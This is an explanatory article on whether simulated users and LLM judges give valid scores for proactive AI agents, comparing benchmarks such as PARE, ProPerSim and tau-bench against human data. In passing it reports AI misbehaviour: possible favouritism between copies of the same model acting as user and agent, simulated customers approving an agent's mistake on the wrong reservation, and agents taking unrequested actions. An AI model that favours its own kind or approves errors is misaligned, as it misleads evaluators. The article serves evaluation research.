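# Validity of simulated users and LLM judges in evaluating agent proactivity

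## How a simulated test of a proactive agent works

A proactive agent is an AI system that offers help or acts without being asked. Most assistants built on large language models are reactive, meaning they wait for a user to type an instruction. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang et al., 2024) gives the example of an email in which John suggests a meeting. A proactive agent notices the email and offers to schedule the meeting, whereas a reactive agent does nothing about it until the user asks.

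Testing a proactive agent requires a user, because the value of an unrequested offer depends largely on whether the user wanted it. Many published tests use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to behave as the person the agent serves. An LLM judge, another language model, often grades the agent's conduct from a record of it. The scores show how the agent would perform with people only if the simulated user and the judge respond as people do; otherwise, they show only how it performs with other models.

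### Offering help and acting without asking

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. It distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent may prepare, by gathering or organising material without showing it or changing anything; suggest, by offering help for the user to review; or execute, by acting without further confirmation. The right depth can vary within one person's work. In the paper's example, a developer lets an agent edit test code freely but insists on reviewing changes to the application itself.

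A proposal is an unprompted offer that the user can accept, refuse or ignore before the agent carries it out. Unprompted action is the wider term for any step the agent takes without being asked, whether or not it makes a proposal first. Researchers can count users' decisions on proposals, but when an agent deletes a file or sends a message without asking first, there is no decision to count, and somebody has to judge afterwards whether it should have acted.

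An agent can also be proactive in a milder way, within a conversation the user started. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the car the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing in reverse order of installation, so that the first things needed come out first. The user never asked for packing advice and had no chance to accept or refuse it before the model gave it.

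### Why researchers use models in place of people

The most obvious reason to simulate users is that recruiting people is expensive. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in PARE, a simulated phone. Its main experiment ran each agent through 143 scenarios four times, for a total of 4,004 runs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, all started by the user, and tested only one agent. Each new agent would require another round of recruitment.

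Simulation also takes time and money. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts an assistant in a simulated home, where it decides every two and a half minutes whether to recommend something. Simulating one resident takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and about $30 in fees for commercial models. Still, a human volunteer would be unlikely to agree to rate an assistant 24 times an hour for two weeks.

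Simulated tests are also easier to repeat than tests with real people. A person remembers a situation they have already met, so a second agent can never face quite the same user. Harfi and colleagues avoid this problem by using fixed conversations. Each new model responds at the same points in the same dialogues, and its answers are marked against the same criteria. Nathani and colleagues don't fix the conversations, but they can restart a scenario as often as they like with the phone in the same state.

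Using invented data, such as a made-up inbox, also avoids exposing a real person's private information. An agent that anticipates needs has to watch what its user does, and real records of that activity are intimate. The software Lu and colleagues used to collect their material captured keyboard and mouse input, clipboard contents and browser activity. Kim and colleagues give privacy and the wide variation in what individuals want as their reasons for simulating.

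These are good reasons for running simulations, but none of them is evidence that a model decides as a person would.

### One test, step by step

PARE is a fairly complete example of the procedure. Each scenario specifies what the apps on the simulated phone contain at the start, which events will occur and when, and what counts as success. A coding agent drafted the scenarios, and the researchers checked each for coherence and realism. In one scenario, a user is looking for an apartment and has saved several listings.

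Two language models then alternate for at most ten turns. One plays the user (GPT-5-mini in the main experiment) and the other is the agent under test. The user model moves first. It receives a goal in ordinary language, such as adding a meeting to the calendar after an email about it has arrived. The agent receives only general instructions to observe and help, so it has to infer the goal.

Nathani and colleagues built each app on the phone as a finite state machine, a set of screens with fixed routes between them. The user model can take only the actions available on the current screen. To send an email with an attachment, it must start a message, set the recipients, attach the file and press send, whereas the agent can do all of this with a single command. The user model's separate steps matter because each move between screens gives the agent a clue to what the user is trying to do.

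In the apartment scenario, an email arrives that sets a budget. The user model gets a shortened notification, as on a real phone, while the agent gets the full text. The agent is in observe mode, so it can read any app but change nothing, and it ends its turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal. Here it opens the apartment app, compares the saved listings with the budget, finds several that cost too much, and sends a proposal that names them and offers to remove them.

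The user model can now accept the proposal, refuse it, or leave it open while it looks for more information, for example by reading the email of which it has seen only the first line. Its instructions tell it to refuse proposals that are vague, that misidentify its goal or that need apps the phone does not have, and they add, "You have to be EXTREMELY STRICT about accepting proposals." Nathani and colleagues interpret frequent searches for more information as a sign that the agent made its proposals too early. The user model looked for more information after 74.7% of proposals from Gemma 3 4B, the weakest agent, and after 17.8% of those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

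If the user model refuses, the agent goes back to observing. If the user model accepts, the agent enters execute mode, where it can use every function of every app in the scenario. It sends a message only when it has finished or found the task impossible. In the example, it removes the expensive listings, leaving only apartments within the budget in the saved list. When the run ends, a programmed check compares the final state of the apps with the scenario's conditions. No LLM judge grades the agent at any point.

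### Acceptance rate and success rate

Two numbers summarise the runs. The acceptance rate is the share of an agent's proposals that the user accepts:

$$R_{\text{Accept}} = \frac{1}{|P_A|}\sum_{p \in P_A} \text{ACCEPT}(p, G_U)$$

Here $P_A$ is the set of proposals the agent made, $G_U$ is the set of the user's goals, and ACCEPT is 1 if the user accepts the proposal because they believe it will help with at least one of those goals, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent makes eight proposals. The user accepts five, refuses one, and is still looking for information about the other two when the turns run out. The acceptance rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

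The two open proposals count as much against the agent as the refusal does. Between 62% and 80% of the proposals that led the user model to gather information, depending on the agent, were still open at the ten-turn limit. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the published figures imply that roughly 14% of all proposals ended unresolved and about 9% ended in refusal. So "not accepted" in PARE often means that the run reached the turn limit, and a longer limit might well change the acceptance rate without any change in the agent.

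The success rate is the share of the user's goals that the final state fulfils:

$$R_{\text{Succeed}} = \frac{1}{|G_U|}\sum_{g \in G_U} \text{SUCCEED}(g, A_U \cup A_A, S_{\text{final}})$$

$A_U$ and $A_A$ are the user's and the agent's actions, and $S_{\text{final}}$ is the final state of the phone. If the user has four goals and the final state satisfies three, the rate is 3/4, or 75%. Because the formula pools both parties' actions, the rate measures how well the user and agent did together, and it counts goals that the user model reached without the agent's help.

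Acceptance and success rates can differ widely. The user model accepted 63.7% of the proposals from Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, but that agent's success rate was 18.5%. It often identified what the user wanted but failed to do it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an acceptance rate of 78.2% and a success rate of 42.0%. Claude was also inconsistent, succeeding at least once in four attempts on 60.8% of scenarios but in all four on only 18.2%.

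Neither rate measures how often the agent makes proposals. Nathani and colleagues therefore also report the proposal rate, the share of turns in which the agent makes a proposal. An agent that makes proposals in two of ten turns has a proposal rate of 20%. They treat a lower rate as better because too many proposals can annoy the user, but the loop does not measure this annoyance, which is an assumption about people.

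An agent that makes one safe proposal and then stays silent can have a perfect acceptance rate, even if it misses later moments when the user needs help. Lu and colleagues count a moment as a success if the user accepts a proposal, or if the agent stays silent and the user needs nothing. Suppose the user needs help at four of ten moments. The agent makes five proposals, of which the user accepts three, and stays silent at the other five moments, missing one need. Its acceptance rate is 3/5, but it scores 7/10 under Lu and colleagues' rule because four of its silences also count as successes. An agent that never spoke would still score 6/10, because the user needs no help at six of the moments. Benchmarks thus use "acceptance" to mean different things, and their percentages should not be compared directly.

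### Who plays the user and who grades

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two jobs that simulators do in such tests: they generate the user's side of the interaction, and they evaluate the agent. The four designs below divide the work differently. (ProactiveBench, the benchmark of Lu and colleagues, and ProactBench, that of Harfi and colleagues, are unrelated in spite of their names.)

| Benchmark | Who plays the user | Who grades | Where people took part |
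|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveBench, Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o in generating the training data; nobody in the test itself, which uses 233 events from real computer use | A reward model, meaning a judge trained on human labels | People supplied the recorded activity; annotators labelled proposals |
| PARE, Nathani and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | The user model, by accepting or not; a programmed check of the final state | The researchers checked the scenarios; no person played the user |
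| ProPerSim, Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, with one of 32 invented personalities | Gemini 2.0 Flash, on preference, frequency, timing, and communication and safety | 353 survey respondents helped to select the criteria; graduate students reviewed simulated days and a sample of grades |
| ProactBench, Harfi and colleagues | A language model that follows the orders of a planner model | GPT-5.4, against criteria written before the agent answers | Raters regraded a sample of replies and, in another study, chose between pairs |

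These jobs sometimes overlap, although the table lists them in separate columns. When the user model in PARE accepts a proposal, its decision is both a step in the interaction and part of the agent's score. In ProPerSim, the judge is given the simulated resident's preferences and grades in character as that resident. ProactBench separates the roles more, since its judge sees the conversation and the criteria but has no description of the user. In ProactiveBench, no real or simulated user decides how to respond during the test, and the reward model's verdict is used instead.

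Zhou and colleagues point out that a simulator can resemble people in one role and differ from them in another, so they report the scores for behaviour and evaluation separately. The distinction matters when checking a benchmark against people, because a model that writes convincingly like a customer may still be easier or harder to please than a real one.

The human work listed in the last column, which includes choosing criteria, labelling examples and marking written records, is useful, but none of the four designs put an agent's offers to a person in the middle of their own work. Kim and colleagues report that three graduate students found 92.6% of the simulated users' evaluations reasonable. An observer may find either a refusal or an acceptance reasonable in the same situation, so this figure doesn't show which one a real resident would have chosen.

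More recent work simulates longer periods. Proactivity-Gym, a testbed by Oh and colleagues, has ten scenarios that each cover seven to ten simulated days, with three user personalities per scenario. The simulated user's feedback can change what happens later. In a separate study, Oh and colleagues asked 30 people about proactive assistance using written scenarios. This gives some evidence of what people prefer, but the participants did not play through the same days as the simulated users, so the study does not compare the two.

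### Three questions about validity

Whether a simulation is "realistic" is too vague a question to answer, and it conceals at least three that can have different answers.

Level agreement means that average rates are similar for simulated users and people. If people accept 40% of an agent's proposals, simulated users also accept about 40%. Effect agreement means that a change to the agent changes both groups' responses in the same way. If waiting until the user has read an email raises acceptance by ten percentage points among people, it raises acceptance by about ten points in the simulation. Rank agreement means that agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people. If people accept more of agent A's proposals than of agent B's, so do simulated users.

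A simulation can be right in one of these respects and wrong in another, as some invented figures show. Say that people accept 40% of A's proposals and 30% of B's. A simulation that returns 70% and 60% gets the difference exactly right, but its level is 30 points too high for each agent. One that returns 50% and 20% gets the average and the order right but triples the difference. One that returns 34% and 36% is within six points for each agent, closer than either of the others, but ranks B above A. Accuracy about level guarantees the right difference and order only if the level is exactly right for every agent, which no one should expect.

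Comparisons with human users show failures of this sort, although the clearest examples come from outside proactivity. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated with human users on tasks that the user started. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks, where agents succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. They overestimated it on moderate tasks, where the success rate with people was 39.0%. Level agreement therefore failed in both directions, which an average over all tasks would partly hide.

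The best evidence for the gap between level and effect comes from social science. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to predict the answers of 59,508 participants from 62 countries in experiments on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' average error in predicting individual answers was 1.07 times that of simple regression, but their error in estimating how much an intervention changed those answers was 2.10 times that of regression. Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a careful developer might. With that prompt, the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

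These were surveys in which no agent made offers, so the gap may differ in size for proactive agents, but the same reasoning applies. A developer could adjust a simulated user until it accepted exactly as many proposals as people do and still not know whether it would respond as people do if the agent became more cautious or spoke up later. Choosing between two agents requires only that tests with simulated users rank them in the same order as tests with people, but this also has to be checked against people. Nathani and colleagues report that the ranking of agents stayed the same when they changed the model that played the user, but that comparison was between simulations.

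## Whether simulated users accept unprompted offers as people do

In PARE, the simulated phone that Nathani and colleagues built, one language model plays the user, and its answers to an agent's proposals determine the agent's acceptance rate. Those answers depend on what the researchers told the model about its goal, what it can see when a proposal arrives, and how strict they told it to be.

### What the user model knows when it decides

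The user model usually gets its goal in a sentence or two. One example from Nathani and colleagues is "You received an email about a meeting with Alice. Schedule it on your calendar." Suppose the agent now offers to put the meeting with Alice in the calendar. The user model has the goal and the offer in front of it as two short texts, and they match almost word for word. (The published prompt allows for scenarios with no such description. There the user model must take its aim from notifications and its own actions, which is closer to a person's position.)

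A person who has just read Alice's email may have no such goal in mind. They may want to see her but not that week, or they may not have thought about the calendar at all. To answer the offer, they have to work out what they want, and then whether they want an agent to do it. The user model starts with the goal already set, so it should recognise and accept a correct guess more easily than a person would.

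Giving the user model its goal as text can also make it refuse offers that a person would accept. It is instructed to refuse a proposal that misunderstands its goal, so it may also refuse a useful offer about something the goal doesn't mention. A person might welcome that offer because they had forgotten the matter. Supplying the goal this way could therefore raise or lower acceptance, depending on the proposal, and PARE has no human data to show by how much.

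The user model's view is more realistic. Like a phone's owner, it sees its own screen and notifications but not the agent's searches through other apps. But the owner also knows who Alice is and how the agent's last few offers turned out. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their user model has no fatigue, mood or personal level of trust. They note that some people would accept without checking, while others would refuse a good proposal because it came at the wrong moment.

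Some evidence suggests that whether people accept help depends on its timing. In a study by Oh and colleagues, 30 people responding to written scenarios often rejected help that competed with a task in progress. They accepted it when the agent scheduled the work for their inactive hours, even if the result would need correcting. The participants were only imagining these situations, but a simulated user that only compared each offer with its goal would miss this effect of timing.

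### One strict prompt and three user models

PARE's prompt tells the user model to reject a proposal if it is not sure, and twice tells it to be extremely strict. Nathani and colleagues report no runs with a milder prompt, so nobody knows how much this wording lowers acceptance. They did vary the user model, pairing each of four agents with three different ones. Each pairing ran four times on 50 scenarios, for 200 runs per pairing and 2,400 in all. The table gives the results in percent, with standard errors.

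| Agent | Accepted by GPT-5-mini | Accepted by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Accepted by Qwen 3 4B | Success with GPT-5-mini | Success with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Success with Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8 ± 2.4 | 49.5 ± 1.1 | 80.0 ± 2.9 | 45.5 ± 2.2 | 26.0 ± 2.4 | 36.5 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 ± 1.4 | 34.7 ± 1.2 | 77.0 ± 1.8 | 37.0 ± 2.4 | 25.0 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 ± 4.5 | 32.9 ± 2.1 | 74.6 ± 3.5 | 35.0 ± 2.4 | 26.0 ± 1.8 | 44.5 ± 2.6 |
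| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6 ± 2.5 | 23.9 ± 0.8 | 76.4 ± 4.2 | 20.0 ± 1.4 | 13.5 ± 2.1 | 11.5 ± 1.0 |

The Claude agent's acceptance rate is 49.5%, 79.8% or 80.0%, depending on which model plays the user. The Qwen agent's is 23.9%, 61.6% or 76.4%, a range of more than 50 points. As the user, Qwen 3 4B accepted about three quarters of every agent's proposals despite being instructed to be extremely strict, so "extremely strict" evidently sets no particular threshold. At most one of these user models can be close to people's acceptance rate, and nothing in the study shows which.

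The choice of simulated user also changes how much a better agent appears to improve acceptance. The Claude agent leads the Qwen agent by 18.2 points with GPT-5-mini as the user, by 25.6 with Claude and by only 3.6 with Qwen.

Nathani and colleagues defend GPT-5-mini as the default user model because both its acceptance rates and its success rates vary enough to tell agents apart. It is a reasonable compromise, since the other two user models each do this better on one measure and worse on the other. But a user model could separate agents very well and still refuse proposals that people would accept, so this argument doesn't show that GPT-5-mini responds to offers as people do.

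### Whether the ranking is preserved

The claim that matters most for a benchmark is that the relative order of the agents stays the same with all three user models. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, gives a simple test:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - T_1)(n - T_2)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of agents that both user models put in the same order, $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $n$ the number of all pairs, which is six for four agents. $T_1$ and $T_2$ count the pairs that tie under each user model. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The published rates yield these values:

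| User models compared | Tau for acceptance | Tau for success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and Claude | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini and Qwen | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Claude and Qwen | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The claim nearly holds for acceptance. The one exception is that the Qwen user accepts slightly more from the Qwen agent than from Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference is 1.8 points with a standard error of about 5.5, well within sampling error. The Qwen user's results can't confirm the order either, because its widest gap between any two agents is 5.4 points, with a standard error of 4.5. And with only four agents, two user models answering at random would agree perfectly on the order one time in 24.

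The claim fails for success. With GPT-5-mini as the user, the Claude agent beats Gemini 3 Flash by 10.5 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.3$. With Claude as the user, the two tie. With Qwen as the user, Gemini leads by 8.0 points, with a standard error of 2.8. Both leads are about three times their standard errors, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. The Qwen agent finishes last with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen as the user, but no pair of the other three agents keeps its order.

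This reversal might not hold on other scenarios, since the standard errors reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same 50. In the main experiment, with 143 scenarios and GPT-5-mini as the simulated user, Claude and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded almost equally often (42.0% and 42.1%), so Claude's 10.5-point lead may be specific to the smaller set.

The published figures may also contain an error. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Gemini 3 Flash has a success rate of 35.0% and a proposal rate of 16.3% in the smaller study. These are closer to Gemini 3 Pro's figures in the main experiment (35.1% and 16.5%) than to Flash's own (42.1% and 19.1%), while the other three agents' proposal rates are nearly the same in both. A mislabelled row would explain this, but so might an unusual set of scenarios. If the row is wrong, the reversal between Claude and Gemini is doubtful, but Claude's lead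 over GPT-5 would still shrink from 8.5 points with GPT-5-mini as the user to 1.0 with Claude and zero with Qwen.

It makes sense that success should depend more on the user model than the order of acceptance does, because replacing the user model changes the task as well as whether the agent's proposals are accepted. The user model also opens apps, completes steps itself and leaves clues for the agent. All four agents looked up more information when Qwen played the user, with 20.9 to 25.8 read actions per scenario, compared with 15.6 to 20.5 for the other two user models.

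Nathani and colleagues also looked for favouritism between copies of the same model. They concluded there was none because the Claude agent has the highest acceptance rate whichever model plays the user. The size of its lead is a better test. Claude leads GPT-5 by 14.8 points when Claude plays the user, 9.1 when GPT-5-mini does and 3.0 when Qwen does. The Qwen agent has the lowest acceptance rate except when Qwen plays the user. Neither pattern is strong evidence of favouritism, since the gap between 14.8 and 9.1 is less than twice its standard error, but the data don't rule it out.

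### Proposals that the user model never decided

The acceptance rate counts undecided proposals against an agent, and some agents have more of them than others. In the main experiment GPT-5-mini responded as follows, in percent of each agent's proposals:

| Agent | Accepted directly | Refused directly | Looked for information | Run ended before any response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72.1 | 7.8 | 17.8 | 2.3 |
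| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.6 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 7.4 | 23.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.3 | 14.1 | 26.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0 | 6.4 | 74.7 | 2.8 |

The prompt instructs the user model to refuse when in doubt, but with every agent it searched for information more often than it refused. For the six strongest agents, 25% to 30% of these searches ended in acceptance and at most about 10% in refusal. The rest reached the ten-turn limit before the user model accepted or refused.

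Claude's overall acceptance rate is 78.2% and GPT-5's is 70.2%, but almost all of this gap comes from runs that ended too soon, not from how welcome the proposals were. The user model left about 14% of Claude's proposals and 22% of GPT-5's undecided. It refused almost the same share of each, between 8% and 9%, counting refusals after a search. Among the proposals it did decide, it accepted about 90% of Claude's and 89% of GPT-5's.

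A longer limit might not make the two agents equal, because a user who is still checking after several turns may eventually refuse. Nathani and colleagues suggest testing larger turn budgets. A person using a real phone faces no cutoff at the tenth turn and may never answer.

### Ten human studies with simulated participants

No published study appears to have compared how many of the same agent's proposals people and simulated users accept. The closest attempt is *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reran ten published studies of people and assistants, most of them about the home, with generative agents in place of people.

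The GIDEA platform uses GPT-4o for both the simulated participant and the assistant. Each simulated participant gets a personality score and a background, such as age and familiarity with technology, based on the original study's sample. If the original participants were observed at home, GPT-4o writes a day's schedule for the simulated participant, and the assistant speaks up during that day. If they were shown storyboards, the simulated participant reads them as text. Afterwards, the simulated participant answers the original questionnaire.

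Xuan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the original findings and the simulated results as answers to 25 research questions, then measured how similar each pair of answers was in meaning. The average similarity was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, with 0.91 for interview studies and 0.82 for Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates the assistant. These scores are weak evidence about acceptance. The same model wrote both summaries to the same instructions, and two summaries that give the same reasons for refusing an interruption can be very similar even if one group refused twice as often. The original papers may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, which could have influenced the simulated participants' answers. The researchers gave the model only high-level findings to summarise, but that precaution doesn't remove this risk.

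The results for individual studies are more informative:

| Original study | What people did | How the simulated participants compared |
|---|---|---|
| 47 people, eight storyboards | Rated an assistant's unprompted interventions | Same median rating in seven scenes, one point lower in the other |
| 15 people, nine storyboards | Ranked interventions by usefulness and invasiveness | Usefulness within one rank in seven scenes. People ranked an assistant that cleared up a disagreement as the most invasive; the simulated participants ranked it sixth |
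| 18 people, three weeks at home | Answered or ignored a smart speaker | Answered a larger share at most hours of the day |
| 40 people, one week at home | Accepted or declined an invitation to talk | Closer during work, media use and socialising; clearly different during sleep, self-care, rest and chores |

Simulated users match people best when the people were also judging a described scene, and worst when the people had to respond in the middle of their day. In the study with 40 people, the simulation accepted too often in some situations but not all. Xuan and colleagues describe extremely high acceptance rates during sleep and self-care, and much lower ones when participants were resting or doing chores, or had just come home. An average would hide these errors, which matter for proactive agents because choosing the moment is a large part of their job.

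Overall, though, Xuan and colleagues conclude that simulated participants responded to contact from the assistant more often than people did, since people often ignored it, put it off or declined it. They attribute this to the simulation's lack of emotion, mental load and background noise, and to language models' tendency to answer almost any question. This is rare evidence of compliance bias in response to unprompted contact, although the assistant was often inviting participants to talk rather than proposing to carry out a task.

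In this comparison, GPT-4o replaced the assistant or its hidden operator as well as the participants, and detailed logs of what people had been doing were not available. The two groups therefore did not receive the same offers at the same moments, and some of the higher response rate may come from the assistant picking easier offers. In a later study from the same group, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 real people more often preferred an assistant that was trained on simulated interactions and then adapted to the participants. That is evidence about the assistant, and only indirectly about whether simulated people accept the offers that real people would.

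### Scores in place of decisions

In ProPerSim, Kim and colleagues' simulated home, a judge model scores each recommendation, and the simulated residents neither accept nor refuse it. The model marks the recommendation pass or fail on each of four criteria, and the passes add up to a score from 0 to 4. The researchers first tried a graded scale for each criterion but dropped it because the ratings were inconsistent.

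Kim and colleagues checked the simulated residents' daily behavior more thoroughly than their scores for recommendations. Ten graduate students read one simulated day for each of the 32 residents and gave an average of 8.25 out of 10 for naturalness and 8.02 for fit with the resident's described habits. They found mistakes in about 5% of the actions. The only check on the scores was a review by three students, who found most of them reasonable. The paper concludes that the residents evaluate recommendations "at a level comparable to that of humans", but no person independently scored the same recommendations for comparison.

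After training on these scores, an assistant made about six recommendations an hour instead of 24, and its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3. Kim and colleagues call the new rate more realistic and user-friendly. The simulated residents reward this rate, but whether a person at home would tolerate a suggestion every ten minutes is an open question. The scoring may also favour making recommendations over staying silent. On the criterion of personal preference, recommendations averaged 0.83 after training, while decisions to stay silent averaged about 0.61.

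### Customers who were free to refuse

All of these simulations gave the user a goal or a character. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) argues that this conceals an important failure, because a participant told to book a flight never really decides against it. The same objection applies to paid volunteers who play a customer with a set task. Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom later paid. The agent was selling rather than offering help, so the results apply to proactive assistants only by analogy, but the customers were spending their own money and could leave.

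Chen gave a language model the conversation so far, at up to three points per conversation, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then assigned the real and simulated messages each to one of five stages, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Both messages followed the same history, so this method avoids the main weakness of GIDEA's comparison.

Simulated messages were on average 0.09 of a stage closer to buying than real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 of a stage closer for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. The share who seemed to be considering the purchase was 21.9% for real non-buyers and 40.1% for simulated ones, while the share deciding to buy was almost the same. Simulated customers showed interest where real ones refused, for example by asking about the price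 when the real customer said "not now".

PARE's user model also tends to look for more information rather than refuse. Without data from people in the same scenarios, we can't tell whether it searches where they would refuse, but Chen's result is a reason to check. If it does, the simulated acceptance rate could be about right even though the simulation greatly understates how many people refuse.

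Chen also told the simulator that it might be uninterested, curt or impatient. This cut the average error to about a fifth of its former size. But the gap between buyers and non-buyers only narrowed from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations, because the simulator now showed too little interest when it played people who had bought. The instruction made it refuse more often without making it refuse in the same cases as real people. A stricter prompt in PARE could have the same effect, even if it made the overall acceptance rate match people's.

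Evidence from conversations that users started also gives little reason to expect one correction to work for all simulators. Simulated customers are politer than real ones, and *Lost in Simulation* reports that prompts limiting politeness helped only partly. Other simulators need the opposite correction. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found that a GPT-based simulator disputed an assistant's challenge in 27.1% of replies, compared with 20.5% for people.

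Proactivity-Gym, the testbed of Oh and colleagues, sets the simulated user's strictness with fixed rules instead of prompts. The rules decide whether the user approves an action, and the language model only writes the reply. The approval threshold therefore stays the same whichever model is used, and anyone can read it. Whether that threshold is right still depends on how well the rules describe people.

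## How simulated users react to an agent's mistakes and disagreement

When an agent acts without proposing the action first, the user can respond only afterwards, by objecting, correcting the agent, undoing the action or giving up on the agent. A simulated user needs to react in these ways too, because if it carries on politely after the agent changes the wrong booking, the conversation contains no sign that the change was unwanted.

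No published study appears to compare how people and simulated users react to the same unprompted action. The closest evidence comes from conversations in customer service, ordinary chat, sales and shopping in which the agent made a mistake, disagreed with the user or pushed for a sale. Users started most of these conversations.

### 451 people and 31 simulators as customers

Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which customers ask an agent to book flights, change orders or return goods. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions that give a goal and some constraints. Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions to adults in the United States, who chatted with the agent (GPT-5.2) on a web page and ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations in total.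 Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

Four scores, which rely on word lists and text patterns, describe how the customers behaved:

- Communication style covers features such as message length, politeness and repetition.
- Information pattern covers how early and how densely the customer supplies details such as names and order numbers.
- Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?"
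- Error reaction covers emotional words, accusations and changes of strategy ("on second thought").

Each score averages several measures. For a measure with value $M$ among simulated customers and $H$ among people, the agreement is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's. The agreement score is $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3)$, or about 48 out of 100. The score falls in the same way whether a model is more or less polite than people.

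The User-Sim Index (USI) combines these four scores, $B_1$ to $B_4$, with two others:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\Big(B_1 + B_2 + B_3 + B_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\Big)$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, taken across groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0 on the index, while people compared with other people score 92.7.

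| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's index is low mainly because it doesn't write like a person. Communication style accounts for about 42% of its shortfall, and error reaction for only about 6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 both score within six points of people on error reaction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, scores about half as high as people do. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it imitated users.

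Even a high score on error reaction is weak evidence that a simulator reacts properly to errors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts words in all of the customer's turns, including those where the agent had done nothing wrong. It also compares only overall rates, so a simulated customer that lost patience as often as people do, but in the wrong conversations, would get a perfect score.

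One of their examples comes closer to the problem of unwanted actions. The customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent brings up the wrong reservation. The human customer twice writes "Wrong reservation" and refuses to confirm any changes. When GPT-4o plays the customer, the agent points out that the reservation is for a different trip. GPT-4o apologises, asks for help finding the right reservation, and tells the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. The agent does so. Zhou and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often simulated customers approve a mistake.

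The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. With most general-purpose simulators it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Milder reactions to errors may contribute, and so may the way simulated customers supply information. In one retail task, GPT-4o as the customer gave the agent what it needed in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the human customer typed fragments, had trouble identifying the order and took eight. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following the instructions, so a lower success rate alone does not show that a simulator is realistic.

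### Whose reactions the simulator resembles

*Lost in Simulation* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Its first experiment changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate over all 115 tasks varied by almost nine points. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

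For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and set its level by the share of runs that succeeded, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then completed four tasks each. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, and the calibration error was 15.1 points.

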